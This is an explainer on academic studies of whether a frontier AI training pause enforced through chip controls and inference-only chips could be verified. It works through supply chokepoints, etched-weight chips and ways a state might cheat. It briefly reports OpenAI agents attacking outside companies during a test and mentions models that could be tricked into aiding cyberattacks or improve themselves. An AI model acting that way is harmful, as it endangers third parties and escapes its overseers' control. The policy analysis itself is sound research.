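# Academic studies of whether AI training could be paused and the pause verified, and how fast they are appearing

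## What a compute pause is and what a feasibility study must show

A compute pause is a temporary stop to the training of the most advanced AI models, which governments would enforce by controlling the computer chips that training requires. "Compute" means computing capacity: the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. University researchers and research institutes have been studying since 2025 whether governments could carry out such a pause and whether rival states, above all the United States and China, could verify it. These studies have appeared much faster since the summer of 2026.

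### How developers train and run a model

A model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of data through the program, measures the error in the output, and adjusts billions of weights to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. Each round starts from the weights the last one produced, so the developer cannot easily split the work among scattered machines and combine the results at the end. Thousands of chips have to work in step and exchange results continually, so they usually sit in one data centre or a few, with very fast links between them.

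Inference means running a finished model, whose weights no longer change, to get answers. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. According to AI Central's *Cerebras*, an explainer on the chip company of that name, the bottleneck is how fast a chip can fetch weights from memory, whereas training relies more on raw arithmetic. Because of this difference, engineers can design an inference-only chip, which runs models well but is impractical for training them. An October 2026 study led from the University of California, Berkeley, bases its whole plan for a pause on such chips.

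Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, as *AI Sovereignty* (2026) does in modelling competition between states. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can perform at most 667 trillion FLOP a second in a number format common in training, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At that speed, a hundred thousand chips would perform nearly 10^27 operations (a one followed by 27 zeros) in five months, and a single chip would need about 40,000 years to do the same. Real runs get less out of each chip, but these numbers of chips and months are realistic. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two researchers who worked on the Berkeley-led study, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.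 Anthropic trains and serves its Claude models on a cluster of roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips.

Total FLOP is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, improves over time, so the same FLOP produce a better model each year. Developers also get more out of a model after pretraining, the first big training run. In post-training they let the model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever scored well, and when the model is in use they can let it reason at length before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned early that this shift threatens laws that rely on monitoring the scale of pretraining. The shift also matters for a pause, because much of the computing in post-training goes to generating attempts, which is inference. In a data centre, training a model is therefore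 harder to separate from running it than the definitions imply.

### Why chips are easier to control than code or ideas

Algorithms and weights are information, so anyone who obtains a file of weights can copy it without limit, and nobody can recall it or make researchers forget a published method. For this reason, the forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for controlling chips instead, and adds that a data centre is easy to hide while a chip factory is hard to hide. Fithian would dispute that a data centre is easy to hide at frontier scale (the scale of the most capable AI so far). AI chips are expensive capital goods that leave records when companies make them, sell them and write them off against tax, and a fleet of 100,000 is difficult to disguise as something else.

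There is less disagreement about the factories. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, as members of the Berkeley-led group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Later in the supply chain, *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites 2025 figures showing that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and about 90% of its advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. If those shares still roughly hold, closing packaging lines would affect AI and little else, while closing the processor factories would also affect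 most other advanced electronics.

Controlling sales is weaker than controlling chips, however. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that authenticate themselves over mobile networks, notes that American export controls govern sales without verifying where chips end up. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be over 30,000 chips, and a year at that rate would exceed Fithian's figure for Astra, though smuggled chips would probably start out scattered among many buyers. In the cases that reached prosecutors, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Any pause would have to account for some undeclared compute, meaning chips and data centres that a state conceals from the other parties to an agreement.

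### Pause, pacing and ban

Public calls for restraint differ in what would stop and for how long. A pause halts frontier training for a limited period and leaves finished models in use. Pacing deliberately slows frontier development without necessarily stopping it. A ban has no end date, or ends only when some condition is met.

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not act. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a threshold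 in training compute as one way to define "more powerful", and answered the worry about foreign competitors by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. No pause followed. That answer does not work for a ten-year pause, which the Berkeley-led group proposes, and this is much of the reason verification now takes up so much of the literature. In September 2025 the institute published a call of the third kind, for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

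In 2026 the calls came from inside the industry. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on 28 July. One count put its signatories at 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and a later figure from the think tank IFP put them at over 1,300. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of improving AI. They wanted the ability to slow down and did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination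 to pace automated research* points out. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down. The feasibility studies try to find out whether those tools can exist.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside companies during a test. Amodei proposes three steps:

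1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

"Pacing does not mean halting model training," Amodei writes. He argues that the 2023 idea of a pause "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), but that an extra year or two would now be valuable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A feasibility study can test only the first of these claims.

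A pause can also come before pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes pausing training until the government has measures in place that let it resume at a controlled rate. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference.

### Four meanings of "feasible"

People who call a pause feasible or infeasible may be answering any of four questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others.

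Engineers and supply-chain analysts study whether governments can control the chips by mapping who makes what and working out what a given chip can and cannot do. Their answers depend on scale. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a survey of enforcement mechanisms called *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy has a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or chips below which a training run is too small to police. The Berkeley-led authors concede in Mint that someone training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect. They estimate that a run significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Whether chip controls keep working depends on how long the gap between those two scales lasts, since better algorithms shrink the run that a given capability requires.

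Even a pause that governments can enforce in principle fails if they detect cheating too late. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and the response window is the time a state has to act after a rival secretly resumes development. Feasibility studies test monitoring methods, estimate how soon inspectors would notice a violation, and compare that delay with the time a cheat would need to reach dangerous capabilities. The forum post *AI breakout time* argues that the window is shorter the later a pause begins, because existing models speed up the development of their successors. A cheat would therefore cover the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities faster than the fifth before it. This argument isn't based on measurements, but it gives a reason to doubt that a verification system good enough for one year's models will be good enough for the next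 year's.

Opinions differ widely on whether inspectors could verify a pause today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that American and Chinese inspectors could verify even fine-grained limits if they had physical access to the companies and read-only access to their messages, code and records of chip use. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will take some time to become reliable. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* rejects the idea of a pause because frontier capability is difficult to verify. But inspectors could count chips and read logs without measuring how capable a model is, so this is a stronger objection to limits on capability than to limits on training.

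Game theorists study whether states would keep the agreement by writing down what each side gains from cheating, how likely it is to be caught, and what it then loses. Their results depend on the payoffs they assume. Historians of arms control look at how states behaved under earlier treaties. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and Fithian's co-author, told Nautilus that their group studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is doing so. That assumption is reasonable for a study of enforcement, but it means the group's ten-year figure holds only if both countries keep wanting to pause for all ten years.

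Whether governments would ever sign is a question for political scientists, pollsters and diplomats, and it is the one with the thinnest evidence. In one simulation, *GPS-Bench* (2026), language models played 13 parties to the dispute over the 2022 American chip export controls, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese foundries and the toolmaking countries. When the simulated parties were free to propose joint actions, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both the American and Chinese sides. When each party had to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both sides, and these traded older chip technology and verified lower-tier chips but left out the most advanced technology. Language models playing governments are weak evidence about governments, and the scenario was export controls, not a pause. Still, the result fits Holliday's view that political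 willingness is possibly the hardest part of a pause. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, but holds that political will might shift dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

### What a halt would require

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a short workshop paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), gives the most systematic list of mechanisms for a pause. It starts with three activities that authorities might need the capacity to restrict: training, inference and post-training. Which of these restrictions matters depends on when the halt comes. If dangerous models already exist, limiting new training achieves little, and authorities must govern how people run and modify those models.

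The paper lists 35 interventions under these capacities, in six groups, and grades each for technological readiness. According to these grades, 15 face no technological hurdle, 12 need significant effort before real-world use, and 8 have no working prototype.

| Group | No technological hurdle | Significant effort needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; inspecting and continuously monitoring data centres | Gathering compute into declared data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
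| Chip manufacturing | Spotting new factories; verifiably shutting factories down | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips carry built-in controls |
| Compute monitoring | Setting limits on training compute; controls at data-centre level | Setting capability limits; choosing which data centres to monitor; inference-only hardware | Monitoring through chip hardware or through software; controls on consumer computers |
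| Other monitoring | Capability reports; outside evaluations; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
| Limiting proliferation | Restricted user access; limits on open release | Securing weights and algorithmic secrets | Models tied to particular hardware; models that resist further training |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; rules against AI models assisting AI research | Banning lines of research; surveillance of research | None |

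The grades are the authors' preliminary judgements, not experimental results, and they cover only technology. Espionage and the tracking of individual scientists therefore count as ready, because they face no technical obstacle. Most of the methods in the table that rely on people, paper and buildings are available, but few of those that rely on trustworthy features inside the chip are.

Barnett and colleagues then match the interventions to five plans for a halt. All five need substantial control over compute, and most rely on something in the last column. A moratorium on chip production, one of the two plans they devised, avoids part of the difficulty because states would have to verify only that factories had stopped making advanced chips. They think it could delay dangerous AI by decades even without control of existing chips, but only if it comes soon. They cite forecasts that the stock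 of AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and each year of growth adds chips that the moratorium would not cover.

### Who writes the studies

Most of this work comes from university groups, non-profit institutes and independent researchers. The university groups bring together statisticians, philosophers, engineers and lawyers; the Berkeley-led study has more than two dozen authors from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere. The institutes employ full-time researchers on the subject. Independent researchers publish on forums or as preprints (papers made public before or without journal review), and some belong to groups that campaign for a pause.

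An author's affiliation matters more here than in most engineering, because the conclusions depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check, such as how fast algorithms will improve or how many chips a state could hide. An author who wants a pause can in good faith choose the value that favours one each time. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Members of the Berkeley-led group presented in Mint their study's conclusion that a pause is "both feasible and sustainable". None of this makes the work wrong, but readers should know it when weighing the estimates.

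The same caution applies to the companies. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), the analyst Gil Luria suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI could use regulation to keep competitors out. Jensen Huang, who dismissed the doomsday scenarios as unfounded, runs Nvidia, and a compute pause would take its main product off the market.

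## Replacing training chips with chips that can only run models

The Berkeley-led group calls its proposal a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train a frontier model and make inference-only chips instead, so people could keep using existing AI models but nobody could build a stronger one. For the plan to work, engineers would have to be able to build a chip that runs models well but is almost useless for training them, and a handful of governments would have to control the chip supply tightly enough to make everyone switch.

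### The plan in order

Governments would first halt production of chips that can train models, such as the Nvidia chips that fill today's largest data centres. Factories would then switch to making inference-only chips. Holliday told Nautilus that these would restrict certain operations required for training, and that governments could also set them up to run only approved models that had passed safety standards. A chip could have either restriction without the other. Holliday added that the chips would constrain AI systems as well as people, because a model set to work improving itself would have no hardware for training its successor.

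New chips take time to design and produce, so at first the world would keep running AI on its existing chips, which can also train models. Governments would need to register the vast majority of these and check that nobody was training on them. Once the new chips arrived in volume, the old ones would go out of service. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of the group's article in Mint, explain that old chips left in place could fuel a renewed race. With the old chips gone, a state that broke the agreement in its eighth year would have to restart chip production before it could train, which would give other states far longer to notice than if the chips were still in data centres.

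The plan leaves room for some training. With enough cooperation, the group writes in Mint, states could set up internationally governed scientific preserves, where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would let some AI science continue, presumably including safety research, but they would also keep a stock of the forbidden chips in working order, so the size of the preserves matters a great deal. If, as the group estimates, a significant advance beyond GPT-6 Astra takes hundreds of thousands of chips, a preserve with a few thousand would be no threat.

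Holliday talks about a pause of "maybe 10 years", and the Mint article about one of a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Both figures assume that the United States and China want a verified pause, even if they don't trust each other. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a time, and that this might interest China in joining. Fithian says that if one of the two refused and openly kept expanding its AI industry, other countries could slow it down a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one with it.

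The group lists several ways the plan could fail. Policymakers may lack the patience to keep cooperating. Countries might not sustain a pause without a complete enough census of existing chips. Hiding a violation could become easier as algorithms improve. Governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. They would also have to regulate the companies whose models everyone was now using, because a ban on new frontier models would protect those companies from competition.

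### What training needs from a chip

To run a model, a chip passes a token through the model's layers to produce the next one. This is called the forward pass. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training uses the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how a small change to each weight would have changed the error. The backward pass takes about 4N FLOP, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion FLOP per token to run and about 48 billion to train.

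A factor of three is not a large obstacle. Training and running a model differ more in memory, precision and communication. To run a model, a chip must hold the weights, at two bytes each or less, and a record of the conversation so far. The usual training methods store several more numbers for every weight, including its latest correction and running averages of past ones, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight. The 8-billion-weight model therefore takes at most 16 gigabytes to run, not counting the conversation record, and about 128 to train, not counting the intermediate results that the chip saves for the backward pass.

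Training needs more precision than running a model because each training step changes a weight only slightly. A weight stored in three bits can take just eight values, which is often enough for running a model, but an update of one part in a thousand would round to zero. Training also needs more communication, because chips that train together must combine their updates at every step, while chips that run a model can mostly serve different users without exchanging data.

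A designer who wants to prevent training can therefore make the weights unchangeable, cut the memory, drop the finer number formats and slow the links between chips. Cutting arithmetic capacity is harder because inference has two phases with opposite demands, as AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains. In the first, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass, and its arithmetic units limit its speed. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Prefill is essentially the forward pass of training. Amazon designed its Trainium chip for heavy training and then found that it excels at prefill, according to Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium*. Conversely, a chip that is fast at prefill presumably has much of the arithmetic capacity that training needs.

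### A chip with one model built into it

The group's example of an inference-only chip has the design and weights of an approved model built into its circuits. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, unveiled such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It runs only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights.

According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, most AI chips use roughly 90% of their energy to move data and the rest to calculate with it. Taalas avoids most of this movement by making the model's weights part of the circuit. The factory etches them into read-only memory, where a single transistor both stores four bits and does the multiplication that uses them. A smaller area of ordinary fast memory holds the conversation so far and can also hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust how the model behaves.

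The HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 1,900 on the same model for Cerebras, the previous speed leader. AI Central puts the gain over Nvidia's H200 at 74 times, while Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts the gain over Nvidia's chips at about 48 times. These figures imply Nvidia speeds of about 230 and 350 tokens a second, so they probably refer to different chips or settings. The HC1 draws about 200 watts, and ten HC1 cards fit into one air-cooled server that uses 2,500 watts. Taalas puts the cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with about two cents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips on comparable models.

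The HC1 also shows how far the technology has to go. Taalas stored most of the weights in three bits each, which makes the answers worse than those of the same model on an ordinary chip. Its next version will use a standard four-bit format. The model is also tiny, yet it fills 815 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one exposure. Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but at the same density a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips, drawing 25 kilowatts in total. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which saves energy, but the factory would still have to etch all of them. Data would also have to pass from chip to chip for every token, which AI Central considers a categorically harder engineering problem than any involved in the HC1.

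When the model changes, the factory has to alter only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers, and Taalas expects to ship cards about two months after it receives the new weights. Factory inspectors would have to check those two layers, because chips with an approved model and chips with a forbidden one would otherwise be identical.

The commercial objection to such chips is that each one becomes obsolete along with its model. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, still agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. Nexithon Technologies describes the purchase as a bet on whether models will stay unchanged for long enough to justify the hardware. The group points out in Mint that a pause would remove that risk, because nobody would be training replacements. This is one of the plan's more attractive features, since the restriction on training would create a market for the chips that enforce it and give their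 owners a reason to want the restriction to last.

However, permanence would also make a model's faults harder to correct, which would affect the companies' customers. Developers now correct faults by training the model further. If researchers found in the third year of a pause that an approved model could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, the owners of etched chips could only add filters around the model, add an adapter, or replace the hardware.

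### Most inference chips could still train

The industry has been moving towards specialised inference chips for its own reasons, which might seem to make the plan easy to carry out. Google now makes the TPU 8t for large-scale pretraining and the TPU 8i for inference, according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese article on the growing variety of inference chips. OpenAI has designed an inference chip called Jalapeño for its own use, according to Roach's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026). Makers of the fastest token-generating chips increasingly sell through large cloud companies or established chip firms, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), so a government regulating them would have few firms to deal with.

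But these companies designed their chips to be good at inference, and had no reason to make them bad at training. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for combining results across many chips, both of which would be useful in training. Cerebras sells its giant chips largely on their speed at inference, but they can also train models. In a 2025 review of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart warned that developers could adapt some inference chips for training. They estimated that chips suitable for enforcing an agreement were one to four years away.

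A design published in November 2026 falls between the general-purpose chips and the HC1. It fixes the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation) in silicon but lets the owner load the weights. *Exstill* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid throwing the chip away with every new model, since a new release with the same architecture needs only "a training run rather than a new chip". This is useful for a business but a problem for a pause, because although the chip cannot be programmed and probably could not train anything, it would run a secretly trained model just as well as an approved one.

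| Design | Example | What the factory fixes | What it takes to run a new model | Could it train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General inference chip | Google's TPU 8i; Cerebras | Nothing about the model | Loading it | Cerebras can; others probably, at some loss of efficiency |
| Fixed architecture | *Exstill* | The structure of the model | Loading new weights of the same structure | Probably not without a redesign |
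| Fixed architecture and weights | Taalas HC1 | The whole model | A new chip, in about two months | Not the model itself; perhaps its adapters |

Only the last of these designs, with its etched weights, has both of the restrictions Holliday described without needing a lock. The others would need one, such as a circuit that blocks any weights without a valid digital signature from a regulator, and it would have to withstand an owner with a laboratory and years to break it.

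### Who could turn off the supply

The evidence is stronger for the second claim, which concerns industry. The tightest bottlenecks are ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and Zeiss's monopoly on their mirrors. An EUV machine costs around $400 million. *AI breakout time* contrasts this with the $40,000 price of a single chip, because regulators can trace large transactions much more easily than small ones. Anyone who wanted to build a rival machine would first have to master the optics and the lasers, and governments could watch the suppliers and the small pool of experts for each.

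Controlling ASML would mainly prevent new factories from opening. The machines it has already delivered would keep printing chips, at least while spare parts and service lasted, so an immediate halt has to happen at the factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI processors. In his blog post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, David Krueger, who later co-wrote the Berkeley-led study, slightly exaggerates when he says there is "really just one" maker of the most advanced chips, because Samsung and Intel also operate EUV machines. He argues that TSMC's knowledge is spread across the whole company, so no single employee could carry it to a competitor.

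Three companies make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix (the market leader), Samsung and Micron. *Building the Pause Button*, a survey of the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI using 2024 figures, lists them as the only important makers of the high-end versions. Further up the supply chain, the Berkeley-led group points to refined rare earths, supplied by only a few countries, and high-purity quartz, which comes from a handful of places. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so the United States and its allies do not control every part of the supply chain.

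Chips like the HC1 could make these controls simpler. The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it on a 6-nanometre process that is several years old. Today's leading training chips need both, as well as a newer process. If chips like the HC1 could run frontier models, states could close every line that makes high-bandwidth memory or does advanced packaging for AI, and let the processor factories keep running under inspection. Inspectors would then have to confirm that certain buildings were shut, which is much easier than judging what a new chip can do. The group has not proposed this in its published articles, and the rule would also end production of general inference chips such as the TPU 8i.

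Supply controls also remain effective longer than most measures as better algorithms reduce the size of the data centre a violator needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could still keep violators from acquiring new chips at these smaller scales, but that finding hidden chips would become intractable.

### How far China is from its own supply chain

China has had more reason than any other country to build a complete chip industry at home, because American export controls have cut it off from the best foreign equipment. Fithian writes in Nautilus that China has made more progress towards this than any other country but is still not very close. Chinese companies can build the second-best type of lithography machine, but they need other components from abroad. He also says that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

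The older evidence supports his view. In 2024 SMIC, China's leading chip factory, could make 7-nanometre AI chips using the generation of equipment before EUV machines. PauseAI estimated that SMIC was about three years behind and described its yields, the share of chips that work, as low. In November 2025 the Chinese lithography company SMEE was still struggling to support 5-nanometre production at scale, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*.

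Some Chinese chips can train models, though, and that is what matters for a pause. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, reported in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) that by October 2025 Chinese companies had begun to run leading models on domestic chips from Huawei and Cambricon and to train some models on them. Hugging Face later examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site as of May 2026. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which presents the results, found that Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory to have disclosed training on Huawei's chips. Few developers disclose their hardware, so more laboratories may have trained on these chips. American chips still outperformed Chinese ones.

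The chokepoints limit the quality and number of chips China can make, but they don't prevent it from making training-capable chips today. SMIC's existing lines could keep running even if the Netherlands, Germany and the United States closed their part of the supply chain. The agreement would have to cover those lines directly, with inspectors inside Chinese factories, which is one reason the plan needs China's consent. Fithian describes the situation in 2026, but a ten-year pause would run well into the 2030s, and by then a country that had kept working on lithography, secretly or openly, would be in a different position.

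Chips like the HC1 could make consent easier to obtain. A 6-nanometre process is only slightly ahead of what SMIC could do in 2024, so China might be able to make its own etched chips instead of depending on TSMC for its AI services during the pause.

### Krueger's case for targeting chips

Krueger made the most forceful public argument for the plan in an article after the American midterm elections of November 2026. He is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI. He co-wrote the Berkeley-led study with what he describes as a team of 26 researchers, so his article adds no independent support.

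Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, notes that 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. He believes that the voters wanted to stop AI development itself and that a ban on new data centres would not achieve this. Such a ban would leave existing data centres free to train AI, and their owners could replace the chips with better ones every couple of years. It would also have no effect abroad. A ban on training-capable chips would cover all of these cases, but only gradually, because the chips already installed would keep working until someone removed them.

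Krueger calls for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, which goes further than the temporary stop described in the study he co-wrote. In his earlier blog post, he wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain, including the factories. Inference-only chips are a concession by comparison, because the factories could stay open and the public could keep using chatbots.

He also states the technical claim more strongly than Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday do. He says inference-only chips cannot advance the frontier even if someone steals them or smuggles them abroad. They write only that nobody could practically use the chips to train new frontier models, and Holliday told Nautilus that even a large number of them would not train one efficiently. These weaker claims are about how much the training would cost, which can be estimated.

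### How bad at training is bad enough?

Suppose that a run well beyond Astra takes 300,000 training-capable chips, in line with the group's estimate of hundreds of thousands. If an inference-only chip trained at a tenth of the speed, a cheat would need 3 million of them. A successful pause would put many millions of inference-only chips into data centres, and a government might well control 3 million legally. At a hundredth of the speed, the cheat would need 30 million, and at a thousandth, 300 million. Better algorithms would reduce all these numbers over the years. A chip that is merely inconvenient for training therefore wouldn't support a ten-year pause, and regulators would probably want inference-only chips to train at least several hundred times slower.

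General inference chips are unlikely to reach such a penalty, since they have the arithmetic and much of the memory that training needs. Chips with etched weights exceed it for their own model, because weights that are part of the circuit can't be changed. However, the owner can still change the adapter, which is small and sits in ordinary memory. Some training methods need no backward pass. They make small random changes to the changeable weights, run the model forward, and keep whatever improves the result. This is very slow for a whole model, but it might be bearable for an adapter on a chip that produces 17,000 tokens a second. A cheat could get at most an adjusted version of an existing model this way. That would be far from a new frontier model, but the adjustment could be enough to remove the model's safety training.

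A regulator could close this gap by allowing only signed adapters or by requiring chips to leave out the memory that holds them. Businesses could then no longer tailor a model to their work, and developers would lose the only way to correct an etched model without replacing it.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, can be split across different kinds of chips, although the discussion so far has treated training as one activity on one set of chips. Producing the attempts is inference, and so is scoring them if another model does it. Only adjusting the weights after each round needs a training-capable chip.

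A cheat could therefore do part of the work on legal hardware. If producing the attempts took 80% of the computing in such a run, the cheat would need only a fifth as many hidden training-capable chips. If it took 90%, a tenth as many would be enough. A cheat who started from an existing frontier model would also not have to pretrain one.

How well this works depends on the design of the inference-only chip. After each adjustment, the improved model should produce the next round of attempts, because a model learns best from its own current mistakes. On a chip with loadable weights, such as the one in *Exstill*, a cheater could load the improved version every few minutes. On an etched chip, the old model would keep producing attempts until a factory delivered new silicon two months later, so a run of a thousand rounds would be infeasible. The exception is again an adapter, which could carry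 the adjustments from round to round. A rule that chips must be unable to train is therefore not enough, and they must also be unable to run anything that regulators haven't approved.

Even if the replacement chips could never be used for training, someone with a hidden set of training-capable chips could train a model on the best answers from the approved models. Developers routinely train one model on text written by another, and the approved models would produce enormous amounts of text. This would help a cheat catch up with the approved models more than overtake them, but the best of thousands of attempts is often better than a model's usual output.

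Fithian's main reply to doubts about cheating is that a fleet the size of Astra's, in a data centre larger than Central Park, is hard to pass off as something else. In Mint, the group expects that a cheat would have to claim the fleet was busy with lucrative inference. This is convincing for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, though, most of the fleet could really be doing inference, and the cheat would have to hide only the smaller part that adjusts the weights. Holliday replies that inference-only chips lack operations needed for training, but this applies only to that smaller part. Inference-only chips could still generate the attempts that the model learns from.

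Capability can also rise without training, when a model reasons for longer or many copies of it work together. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes this shift as the end of an era for governance as well as for training. A hardwired pause would freeze the weights while factories made more and more chips to run them. This would greatly benefit states that fear sudden jumps in ability. They would also need limits on inference if they fear what a million copies of an existing model could do, and the plan is designed to let inference grow.

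### The years before the new chips arrive

The plan is weakest at the start. Scher and Thiergart estimate that suitable chips could be four years away, which is 40% of a ten-year pause, and factories would need more time to replace the world's existing stock. During that time, most AI would run on the old chips, all of which could also train models, with only monitoring to prevent it.

Fithian concedes that the verification tools are unfinished but says researchers have already done a lot of work on them. Some recent progress supports him: *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an ordinary power meter outside the machines can reveal training hidden among declared inference. Others doubt that such measures would be ready quickly. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out conditions that would make its author confident that checks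 on inference slowed training substantially, but reports no prototype that meets them.

If states did not trust the monitoring, they would need cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power is off. This would be easy to verify, but it would end the economic benefits of running AI, which the hardwired pause is meant to preserve. To avoid having to disconnect its chips, a government could order the development of inference-only chips now, before any agreement exists. Taalas and AMD have already begun developing them for commercial reasons. A working chip for a frontier-sized model would shorten the period in which a pause depends on monitoring where the old chips are and how they are used.

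## Counting the chips that exist and finding hidden ones

Millions of chips capable of training AI would already be in data centres when a pause began, and inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Governments would therefore need a chip census, a register of existing AI chips with their owners and locations. No census would find every chip, but it could miss some without leaving anybody enough undeclared compute to break the agreement. How many it could miss depends on how large a training run the agreement is meant to prevent.

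### Building the register

New chips are the easiest to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes a registry in which every advanced chip has a unique identifier and is tracked from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips with features below 14 nanometres, so officials would have few sites where tracking had to begin.

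Officials would have to trace chips that have already been sold. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell, and some from resellers, which a few large distributors supply. The designers and distributors are few and keep good records, but the resellers are small firms spread around the world, and chips are hardest to trace through them. Customs records show which country a shipment entered, and tax records show who claims to own it. Fithian told Nautilus that businesses reliably declare such purchases because they would otherwise lose large tax savings. A government running a secret programme has no such motive, so for the most dangerous violators the seller's records are better evidence than the buyer's.

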